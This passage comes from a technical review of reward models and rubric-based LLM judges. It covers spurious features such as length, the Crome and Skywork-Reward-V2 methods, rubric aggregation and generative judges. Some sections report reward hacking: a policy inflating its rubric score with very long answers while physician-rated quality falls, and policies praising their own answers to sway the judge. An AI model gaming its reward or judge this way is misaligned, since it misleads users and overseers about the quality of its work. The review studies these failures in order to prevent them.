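- **Misallocated memorisation.** The models memorised pairs in which people clearly preferred one answer, although an ideal model would learn a general rule for these and save memorisation for close calls. A larger difference in ratings went with a much higher probability on training pairs but barely affected the probability on held-out ones. Widening the gap on an easy pair lowers the training loss without making new pairs any easier, much like doubling the weights in the toy case.
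- **Dataset artefacts.** In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each answer. The reward model never receives this information but can infer it from style. When the answer from a generally less popular model won, accuracy fell moderately on training pairs and substantially on held-out ones. In Community Alignment, the models memorised pairs from people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom came from a second wave of recruitment. These people did not differ from the others in English proficiency or choice of topics.
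- **Overgeneralised rules.** Length and compliance influenced scores more on held-out pairs than on training pairs. The models applied the rule that longer or more compliant answers are better, and memorised the exceptions. The most heavily memorised PRISM pairs often had a very short winner, sometimes a single word.

The last pattern matters most for unfamiliar data. A memorised exception can override the rule about length on a training pair, but the model has only the rule to apply to a new prompt for which a one-word answer or a refusal is best.

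These results are associations, so they don't prove that a feature caused a model's errors. The study's training setup may also have strengthened them. For PRISM, the loss included the difference in ratings, which could explain part of the first pattern, although the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss did not include it. The team also trained for three passes over the data, even though held-out accuracy peaked after one and then fell from 65% to 63% for PRISM and from 72% to 69% for Community Alignment. A developer who stopped at the peak would probably see less memorisation. A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model gave closely correlated results, but nobody has repeated the study at the size of the leading reward models.

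### Adding counterexamples

The toy case suggests correcting for a misleading feature by adding pairs in which the worse answer has that feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests this remedy on existing reward models.

The researchers labelled answers in the original Skywork training data for features such as length, jargon and vagueness, and found that these features often accompanied the preferred answer. They then fine-tuned the reward models on ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena mixed with new pairs they wrote to teach a model to disfavour the features. The models' excess preference shrank for all five features tested, most of all for jargon and vagueness.

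This approach requires the developer to know the misleading features in advance. It can also overcorrect, since extra length sometimes makes an answer better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment that tried to remove length bias in two ways, by balancing the lengths in the training pairs and by giving length a separate scalar head. Both methods weakened the link between length and reward, but they also lowered overall preference accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. Wang and colleagues' reweighting of the Skywork pairs against style also lowered accuracy on RM-Bench's Easy pairs.

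*Reward Bias Substitution* mainly argues that suppressing one misleading feature makes optimisation rely more on others. This happens in the toy case if formatting is also more common in the winning responses. Holding the weight on length at zero makes the score gap on each training pair smaller, so g stays larger and the weight on formatting grows more than it otherwise would. Reward models can use many other such features, including agreement with the user, the style of particular language models and redundant whitespace.

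*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method meant to avoid the need to list misleading features. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, generates a list of the attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance. These attributes are the "causal rubrics" of the title, and Crome uses them only to create training pairs. The finished reward model receives no criteria and still outputs a single number.

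Gemini then rewrites existing answers to make one attribute better or worse while changing the rest as little as possible. Each original and its rewrite form a new preference pair. In the toy case, an ideal rewrite would give a difference of (1, 0), meaning that substance changes and length doesn't. Real rewrites fall short of this because a clearer or more complete answer is often longer.

Crome therefore adds neutral pairs. It places two answers under an unrelated prompt, where neither is any use, and labels them a tie. For a tie with score gap Δ, the loss is

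−½[ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)],

which is smallest when the scores are equal. If two irrelevant answers differ by 2 in length, the toy weights (0.6, 1.2) give a gap of 2.4 and a loss of 1.29. The loss falls to its minimum of 0.69 only when the weight on length reaches zero. Nobody has to identify length as the problem, because the tie penalises any feature that still separates the two answers.

Srivastava and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on UltraFeedback with and without these additions and tested them on RewardBench. They also tested RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers written for other prompts. The table gives accuracy for models built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

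| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback only | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% | 79.1% |
| With RRM | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| With Crome | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% | 85.5% |

Crome also had the best average with two other base models, beating RRM by 2.6 and 5.5 points. Most of its advantage came from safety and reasoning. On hard chat, where the pairs contain deliberately misleading answers, it scored below RRM with two of the three base models.

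Some of the improvement may come from Gemini itself, since its rewrites add information about safety and correctness that UltraFeedback lacks. The team also had a weaker model, the open 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, write the pairs for training a related kind of reward model that reads both answers at once. Average accuracy rose by 4.5 points over ordinary training, compared with 6.6 points when Gemini wrote the pairs.

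Models trained with Crome also remained sensitive to wording. In the same experiment with Gemma 3 as the writer, their accuracy fell from 85.2% on RewardBench to 67.9% on a reconstruction of reWordBench's altered pairs, a drop of about 17 points. With ordinary training, it fell from 80.6% to 60.0%, or about 21 points. Training on neutral pairs made by rewriting an answer to match its rival's content gave higher accuracy on the altered pairs than training on ties under unrelated prompts, but lower accuracy on RewardBench.

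Srivastava and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the number of rewritten pairs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of misleading features. One condition is that improving a real quality never changes a misleading feature. They contradict this when they explain the neutral pairs, giving the example of length changing with clarity. The theorem therefore makes the method plausible but doesn't guarantee the result with real rewrites.

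Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, address the same problem by changing the representation the reward model learns from. They assume that hidden variables generate each text, some relevant to quality and others spurious, and prove that the relevant ones can be identified from data under their assumptions. Their method estimates the relevant variables and trains the reward model on those alone. It reduced reliance on spurious features in synthetic and real data, but like Crome's theorem, its guarantee depends on how well the assumed process describes real text.

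### Protecting the representation

Reward training may also reduce accuracy by damaging the language model. A new scalar head starts with random weights, and the early training steps can distort representations that the model learned from a wide range of text. If those representations place a paraphrase near the original, distorting them also damages the similarities the reward model depends on.

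Yang and colleagues proposed an early remedy in 2024. They kept the original layer that predicts the next word and attached the scalar head beside it, so that both use the same representation. Training then minimises

(1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss,

where α sets the balance. The simplest and most stable version of the second loss rewards the model for giving high probability to the chosen answer. This keeps the representation useful for writing text while the scalar head learns to score it.

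The team trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. They tested the models on held-out pairs and on two datasets outside the training distribution: HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and human votes on MT-Bench answers.

| Training pairs | Method | Familiar | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
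| 400,000 | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Average or minimum of three models | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000 | With text-generation loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Average or minimum of three models | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 40,000 | With text-generation loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

The text-generation loss helped more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, as we would expect if it prevents damage to general-purpose representations. It also made the model less dependent on the amount of training data. On both unfamiliar datasets, a model trained with this loss on 40,000 pairs beat an ordinary model trained on ten times as many.

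However, accuracy was the lowest of all the methods when Yang and colleagues protected the representation completely, by freezing the language model and training only a small network on top. It reached 64% on familiar pairs and 66% to 70% on unfamiliar ones. The pretrained representation evidently needs some adjustment before a small network can predict preferences from it. Representation anchoring, which Le and colleagues tested two years later, also limits changes to the representation without forbidding them, by penalising them.

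Neither method changes the preference pairs, so if longer answers usually win, a model with well-preserved representations can still use length as a shortcut. On RewardBench's hard chat pairs, the text-generation loss raised the 2-billion-parameter Gemma's accuracy only from 38% to between 40% and 42%, still below chance, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral's from 52% to about 55%. The team did not test models above 10 billion parameters.

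### More pairs and better labels

Liu and colleagues made the largest attempt to solve the problem through training data. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 kinds of public source, and 26 million passed their checks. They then used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss to train eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The selection process favors pairs similar to those a reward model gets wrong. In the first stage, people check a small set of pairs with the help of search engines, code execution and other language models. A reward model trained on the data so far then scores these pairs. For each pair the model orders wrongly, the system retrieves up to eight similar ones from the unchecked pool. It retrieves fewer when the model is confidently right. LLM judges label the retrieved pairs, using similar human-checked examples as a guide, and the next model trains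 on the enlarged set. After eight rounds, reward models and LLM judges filter the remaining millions of pairs without further human work.

This resembles a search for counterexamples, but nobody has to name the misleading feature. The effect on RM-Bench was large. The table shows accuracy on the benchmark's three kinds of pair.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork-Reward v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 74.2% | 49.3% |
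| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |

With a Llama model of the same size, the new data reduced the drop between Normal and Hard from 25 points to 8.5. The average over seven benchmarks rose from 69.1% to 85.8%, higher than every earlier public reward model, including 70-billion-parameter models. A Bradley-Terry model can therefore learn to largely discount style, and the low scores in earlier tests were not due to a limit of the method.

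The quality of the pairs explains more of this than their number. In an experiment with an early 16-million-pair version of the data, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the initial model. Training on 1.8% of the checked mixture, about 290,000 pairs, was enough to beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Reversing the labels of pairs that the filters had rejected and adding them back raised scores further. This suggests that many of the public labels were probably wrong.

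The team also measured what made human checking effective, starting from a model with an average score of 71.0. Human labels raised the score by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also received a task description and prompt-specific guidelines written by a language model, and by 3.2 points with the full procedure and its tools. Those guidelines are close to a rubric, so written criteria can improve a Bradley-Terry model through its labels, even though the model never reads them. In a separate comparison, labels from LLM judges without human examples added only 0.1 points.

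Data alone doesn't determine how well a reward model handles misleading style, since the Qwen3 model trained on the same pairs scored 16 points lower on Hard than the Llama model of the same size. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the best model trained only on the 26 million selected pairs averaged 80.0%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, averaged 86.2% at its highest effort setting. The reward model scored higher than o3-mini on knowledge (77% to 68%) but lower on reasoning (76% to 90%) and code (79% to 100%). It outputs only a score, so it can't work through a problem before judging the answer.

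It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from better generalisation. A model trained on 26 million pairs from most of the public preference datasets has probably seen prompts, answer styles and labelling standards close to those in the public benchmarks, so its scores may be higher partly because less of each test is unfamiliar. The distinction matters to developers working in specialised fields with their own standards for a good answer, though hardly to those whose prompts resemble public data.

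## How does an LLM judge turn written criteria into a reward?

A developer in a specialised field may have few preference pairs but can often write down what a good answer should contain. Once an LLM judge has checked an answer against these criteria, the usual way to combine its verdicts into a reward is a weighted average,

r = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and vᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

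### A medical example

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric and its verdicts. The prompt describes a young girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye and long-term decongestant use. She now has chills, double vision when she looks sideways, and a congested optic disc. The likely diagnosis is cavernous sinus thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot in the veins behind the eyes.

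Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote two answers, both with the right diagnosis. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric from the prompt alone, then revised it after reading the two answers.

| Criterion | Weight in first rubric | Weight in refined rubric | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right diagnosis | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Calls it a medical emergency | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Links the pain and decongestants to a nearby infection | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
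| Links the double vision to the sixth cranial nerve | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains the congested optic disc | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains the chills | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Includes a disclaimer or advice to seek care | 2 | 2 | No | No |
| Mentions orbital cellulitis as an alternative | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions high-dose intravenous antibiotics | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Calls for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis | – | 2 | Yes | No |
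| Notes that other cranial nerves may be affected | – | 1 | Yes | No |
| Avoids a wrong main diagnosis | – | 3 | Yes | Yes |

Under the first rubric, both answers score 18/20, or 0.90. Under the refined one, the first scores 25/27 (0.93) and the second 22/27 (0.81).

Breaking the tie matters for training. Most studies of rubric-based rewards use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and gives each an advantage:

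advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. If all the answers tie, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. In a group of two, any difference in reward, however small, gives the better answer an advantage of +1 and the other −1.

A few verdicts can therefore determine what the model learns. The verdicts are hard to check because the answers printed in the paper look shortened. The judge credits the first answer with mentioning other cranial nerves and linking the eye pain to an infection. The printed version does neither, though the full answer may well do both. Without those 4 points, the first answer would score 21/27 and lose to the second.

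### Who writes the rubric?

HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, has about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. Few fields have a comparable set of expert-written criteria, so language models write most training rubrics.

When a model writes the criteria from the prompt alone, they depend on its instructions and its knowledge. Zhang and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to make each criterion a yes/no question about a single point and to include the fact needed to check it. For example, "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" is acceptable, but "Mentions the capital city of Canada" is not. The judge can then grade the answer using the fact in the criterion, but the model that writes the criterion has to supply that fact correctly.

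A reference answer or source documents can supply facts that the writer lacks. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* derives its rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents, which are available to the judge but never to the policy.

A model can also find criteria by comparing answers, as GPT-4.1 did in the medical example. Zhang and colleagues repeat this step. They score a pool of answers with the current rubric, then have GPT-4.1 revise the rubric to distinguish between the top two.

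In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) elicit rubric criteria during training, because no one writing a rubric in advance can anticipate every kind of answer the policy will produce. One of their examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that mentions this gets full marks even if it is padded with an irrelevant fact about solubility, and it gets nothing extra for adding the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

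They also bound the harm from missing criteria. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, but the rubric lists only some of them. The error in the policy's gradient is then at most the total weight of the unlisted criteria, multiplied by a term for how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. Adding criteria lowers this bound, provided that the judge grades correctly and the new criteria are part of the true reward.

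The OnlineRubrics method compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version at each training step. OpenAI's o3-mini lists differences between the answers in each pair that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight new criteria to the human-written ones.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model trained on general prompts. The rubric score uses human-written rubrics for held-out prompts. AlpacaEval is a chat benchmark in which a language model compares the evaluated model's answers with those of a baseline model. Its length-controlled version corrects for the advantage of longer answers.

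| Reward used in training | Rubric score | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Judge's plain rating | 58.8 | 42.2% | 26.9% |
| Model-written rubrics | 58.8 | 39.5% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human-written rubrics plus online criteria | 63.2 | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Human-written rubrics raised the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points but didn't improve the length-controlled rate, so most of the apparent gain came with longer answers. The online criteria improved the length-controlled rate by about 2 points over both the starting model and the human-written rubrics. Some of the new criteria penalised excessive detail, which may have helped.

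### How does the judge grade each criterion?

A judge can grade a response on all the rubric's criteria in one call, as in work by Zhang, Rezaei and their colleagues, or on one criterion per call. Separate calls use more compute but should reduce halo effects, where a good impression on one criterion raises the grades on others.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested both approaches on 5,003 answer-criterion pairs that people had also graded. The choice of approach didn't change their main conclusions. With one criterion per call, three inexpensive current judges matched the human yes/no verdict 70% to 80% of the time on HealthBench and 76% to 79% on students' chemistry answers.

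Adding more judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On criteria with several grades, the judges agreed with one another more than with people. The study also tested Jev, a cheap classifier that returns probabilities without writing any text. On the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

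The reward can use the probability that the judge gives to "Yes" instead of a yes/no verdict. This could separate a near miss from a complete failure. However, *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) reports that confident judges give probabilities close to 0 or 1 in practice, so the result is almost the same as yes/no grading. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a similar problem with graded scales, where judges' scores cluster at the extremes.

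A judge can also apply a rubric to two answers at once and pick the better one. These comparisons are enough to measure preference accuracy, but GRPO needs a score for each answer in a group, which grading answers one at a time provides directly.

### How do the verdicts become one number?

The weighted average is called explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the rubric and gives the answer a single rating, usually from 1 to 10. The developer then doesn't need to choose numerical weights, but can't see how each criterion contributed.

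The exact formula for combining verdicts seems to matter little when evaluating fixed answers. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts the same and changed only the weighting and grouping, which did not consistently improve accuracy.

Training is different because the policy can exploit the formula. In a weighted average, a correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care may earn no more than a reminder to drink water, which is much easier to produce. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics with this formula. The model's score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria that training didn't use fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed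 both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

The researchers then grouped the same criteria so that an answer earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. This recovered a third of the lost score on the physicians' criteria. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost nothing, so length alone doesn't explain the drop in score.

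*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a stricter rule, in which the reward is zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. If urgent imaging were essential in the medical example, the second answer would score 0 instead of 0.81.

Withholding the reward when an answer fails any essential criterion prevents easy points from making up for a serious omission, but it also means that one mistake by the judge can remove the reward from a good answer. Suppose an answer meets three essential criteria and the judge gets each verdict right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the answer keeps its reward only 51% of the time.

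### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared rubric-based training with training on a judge's plain rating. They assembled about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science rubrics, both using reference answers. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall (a common mistake).

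They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 16 answers per prompt. They tested three rubric-based rewards:

- **Explicit:** a weighted average, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls avoided.
- **Implicit:** one rating from 1 to 10 by a judge that has read the rubric.
- **Predefined:** an unweighted average over four generic criteria, such as correctness and conciseness, that are the same for every prompt.

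The implicit version did best overall. Compared with a plain 1-to-10 rating, it improved scores in relative terms by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The generic criteria did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics.

Gunjal and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubric rows in this table use implicit aggregation.

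| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain rating | 23.9% |
| Plain rating by a judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone raised the score by about 8 points, and the two together raised it by 12. The gain doesn't require a stronger model to write the rubric. In a similar run, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the rubrics itself without reference answers, and the score was 32.7%.

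These results are probably somewhat biased towards rubrics, because HealthBench also grades answers against a rubric, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. On GPQA-Diamond, where each question has a known answer, the gain was much smaller.

The details of the rubric mattered less than expected. Removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls didn't help because models are bad at anticipating mistakes. Their wording may be another reason. Meeting a pitfall criterion is supposed to count in a response's favor, but the instructions for writing these criteria specify descriptions that begin "Does not mention" or "Recommends". One published example describes a failure to mention a risk, so a judge that took it literally would reward the omission.

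### How small can the judge be?

During training, the judge must grade every sampled answer on every criterion, so a smaller judge can save a lot of computation. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped their smallest judge most. The policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored 26.7% when the judge used rubrics and 22.0% when it gave plain ratings. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the difference was only 0.1 points.

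Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways to get a verdict on one criterion from Qwen3 models as small as 0.6 billion parameters. They had the model write the verdict, compared its probabilities for "Yes" and "No", and trained a probe, a small linear classifier that takes the model's internal representation as input and leaves the model unchanged.

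The table shows how well each method reproduced GPT-4o's verdicts on science answers. The measure is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights "met" and "not met" equally.

| Judge size | Written verdict | Yes/No probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

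The small models' representations evidently contain information about whether an answer meets a criterion, even when their written verdicts are poor. Extracting it takes little data, as the probe on the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 0.805 with labelled answers to just 100 questions.

Xie and colleagues then used the judges to train a 4-billion-parameter policy and graded the result with GPT-4o. The policy's score rose from 0.232 to 0.643 with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe and to 0.594 with written verdicts from the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger judge took 10.7 times as long to judge, but the whole training run took only 1.26 times as long. GPT-4o's labels for the probe had cost about $2.43.

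The 8-billion-parameter probe matched GPT-4o best but didn't train the best policy. Its policy reached only 0.506. Xie and colleagues suspect that the larger probes' scores were too close to the extremes, which left GRPO with little difference between answers.

GPT-4o supplied both the probe's training labels and the final scores, so the policy may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o scores highly. In a blind comparison, though, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained policy's answer to the starting model's in 72 of 100 cases. The training results cover only one policy model and only science questions.

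### Why might rubrics work better on unfamiliar data?

A Bradley-Terry model applies one learned scoring function to every prompt. A rubric can change with the prompt, so a judge can grade a letter of condolence and advice about a lease by different criteria. An off-the-shelf judge also draws on its pretraining, which covers far more subjects than a typical set of preference pairs. Because it was not fitted to a set of preference pairs, it has no such training distribution for new prompts to fall outside.

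Rubrics should also prevent some shortcuts. The weighted average depends only on the verdicts, so two answers with the same verdicts get the same reward, whatever their length or formatting. A rubric that doesn't mention length gives it no weight and, unlike the Bradley-Terry model in the earlier toy case, needs no counterexamples to do so. Zhang and colleagues describe rubric-based rewards as insensitive to irrelevant features by design.

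But this works only if irrelevant features don't change the judge's verdicts. The guarantee is even weaker for implicit aggregation, the most successful version in *Rubrics as Rewards*, because anything in the answer can influence the judge's overall rating.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this directly by editing answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the weighted-average reward changed. Paraphrasing changed it by only about 1 point, as the argument predicts. However, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation, a serious loss of substance, lowered it by only 0.9 points.

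LLM judges also have biases. Rezaei and colleagues cite a case in which policies learned to praise their own answers, for instance by calling their advice the most relevant, which often led the judge to rate the answer as relevant.

In a new field, the rubric writer may not know what a good answer requires. One published science prompt from *Rubrics as Rewards* asks about "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of emulsifiers. The rubric keeps the misspelling and includes an important criterion for explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility. With explicit aggregation, this criterion is worth 13% of the reward, and an answer that says no such substance exists might lose it.

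Grading is also harder in specialised fields. Rezaei and colleagues compared several judges with human graders using AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The judges averaged 0.81 on general prompts and 0.77 on expert ones, even though people wrote the rubrics for both.

Some rubric systems still depend on preference pairs. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues generate criteria by contrasting preferred answers with rejected ones, then use the rubrics to train rubric writers and reward models. If longer answers usually win in those pairs, the criteria may favour length or detail, but a developer can see such a criterion and remove it.

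A policy trained with rubric-based rewards can improve on tasks outside its training data, but this doesn't show whether the rewards themselves would be accurate in a new field. The policy that Xie and colleagues trained on science rubrics improved from 33.5% to 38.8% on GPQA-Diamond, and the one in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* improved on four mathematics and science benchmarks unrelated to its source documents.

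Xie and colleagues tested their probes across science and medicine. On medical answers, a probe trained on science scored 0.718, compared with 0.782 for one trained on medicine. On science answers, the probe trained on medicine scored 0.702, compared with 0.754 for the one trained on science. Switching domains therefore lowered scores by 5 to 6 points, even though the probes' input included a criterion written for each prompt. Like a Bradley-Terry model's scalar head, a probe is fitted to labelled examples, so it can pick up peculiarities of those examples.

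The science probe's score fell from 0.835 to 0.741 on a set that included answers from two other language models. The score for the same model's written verdicts, which were not fitted to these labels, also fell, from 0.443 to 0.394. Part of the probe's drop may therefore be because the answers in this set are harder to grade.

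## Trained on the same pairs, does a generative judge generalise better?

The most controlled way to compare numerical scores with written verdicts is to train a Bradley-Terry model and a generative reward model from the same base model on the same preference pairs. The generative judges get at most generic criteria, so a good result for them is not evidence for prompt-specific rubrics.

The generative model has usually been more accurate than the Bradley-Terry model on unfamiliar data, but equally or less accurate on familiar data. The clearest exception is a comparison at 70 billion parameters, where the Bradley-Terry model was much more accurate on unfamiliar data.

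### The first matched comparison

Mahan and colleagues started every model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained one set on UltraFeedback and another on UltraInteract. Besides an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, they trained PairRM, an earlier design that reads both answers together but writes no text. They also trained four kinds of generative judge, each of which reads two answers and names the better one:

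- The verdict-only judge names the winner straight away, without reasoning.
- The filtered judge writes reasoning and a verdict, then trains on the samples whose verdict matches the label. This recipe comes from STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a 2022 method for teaching models to reason.
- The contrastive judge also learns from its mistakes. Training pairs a sample that reached the right verdict with one that reached the wrong verdict, and DPO makes the first more likely relative to the second.
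- The after-the-fact judge trains on justifications by a model that already knew which answer had won.

The filtered and contrastive judges trained in three rounds. In each round, the latest version of the judge generated reasoning about a new third of the dataset. At test time, each generative judge's verdict was the majority vote over 32 samples.

The table gives preference accuracy for the main models. "Untrained judge" means the base model with a prompt that asks it to reason first.

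| Model | UltraFeedback, familiar | RewardBench, after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract, familiar | RewardBench reasoning, after UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 73–74% | below 78.9% | about 94% | below 50% |
| Verdict-only judge | 73–74% | 78.9% | about 94% | 70.8% |
| Contrastive judge | 73.9% | 81.9% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Untrained judge | 67.8% | 75.2% or 77.8% | 68.8% | 76.6% |

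The paper gives two figures for the untrained judge on RewardBench, so training on UltraFeedback improved it by somewhere between 4 and 7 points.

After training on UltraFeedback, the models differed little on familiar data and only modestly on RewardBench. The verdict-only judge did about as well as the contrastive one on chat, hard chat and reasoning. The contrastive judge's lead came mostly from safety, where it scored 91.0%, against 81.8% for PairRM, the best of the models that give no reasoning. UltraFeedback is about general instruction following, so the judge probably drew on what the base model had already learned about unsafe requests, and writing out its reasoning helped it do so.

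Voting also accounts for much of the lead. After the final training round, the contrastive judge scored 82.6% on RewardBench with 32 votes and 79.2% with a single sample, almost the same as the verdict-only judge. With only one sample per comparison, the reasoning therefore added very little.

UltraInteract and RewardBench's reasoning category both consist mainly of mathematics and code, yet the Bradley-Terry model trained on UltraInteract fell from about 94% to below chance. This suggests that it had learned a cue that was more common in the worse responses of the new pairs, since guessing would have given 50%. The verdict-only judge did better but scored 6 points below the untrained judge. Only the contrastive judge improved on the untrained judge, by more than 10 points.

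On RewardBench's other categories, the untrained judge was the most accurate model, at 78.0%. The contrastive judge scored 75.0%, so specialising in mathematics and code lowered its accuracy on these categories by 3 points. The models that don't reason did much worse.

One of the paper's examples shows what training can add to a judge's reasoning. A user asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer names a dolphin and a shark, and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge compares the answers on criteria such as helpfulness, relevance and depth, finds the second more detailed, and picks it. The trained contrastive judge also notes that the first answer lacks detail, but points out that the user asked for two species, and picks the first.

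### Justifications written after the verdict

The after-the-fact judge is the most informative failure in the study. Like the contrastive judge, it writes reasoning before its verdict, and it did equally well on familiar data. The table shows both judges' accuracy across the three training rounds, with held-out familiar pairs first in each cell and all of RewardBench second.

| Training data | Judge | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
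|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Contrastive | 71.3% / 81.3% | 73.0% / 81.9% | 73.6% / 82.6% |
| UltraFeedback | After-the-fact | 73.1% / 75.8% | 73.6% / 71.9% | 73.2% / 69.5% |
| UltraInteract | Contrastive | 86.5% / 78.0% | 88.4% / 79.9% | 90.2% / 79.2% |
| UltraInteract | After-the-fact | 85.1% / 68.6% | 88.6% / 61.4% | 90.8% / 58.2% |

By the last round, the two judges were within 1 point of each other on familiar pairs but 13 and 21 points apart on RewardBench, so a developer who checked only held-out accuracy would have missed this gap. With UltraInteract, every round made the after-the-fact judge better on familiar data and worse on unfamiliar data.

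Written reasoning is therefore not enough to make a judge generalise. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the justifications were unlike anything the base model would have written. The judge could learn to imitate them on familiar pairs, but on new pairs it produced a different kind of reasoning from the kind it was trained on. A simpler problem may also be that a model that is given the winner can write a plausible justification without finding the evidence that would have identified it. A judge trained on such text would then learn to justify a verdict more than to reach one.

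A third possible explanation is the learning rate, which was 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the after-the-fact judge, 20 times that of the other models. A larger learning rate moves the weights further from the base model, which alone could have damaged the judge's general abilities. Mahan and colleagues did not test the two judges at the same learning rate.

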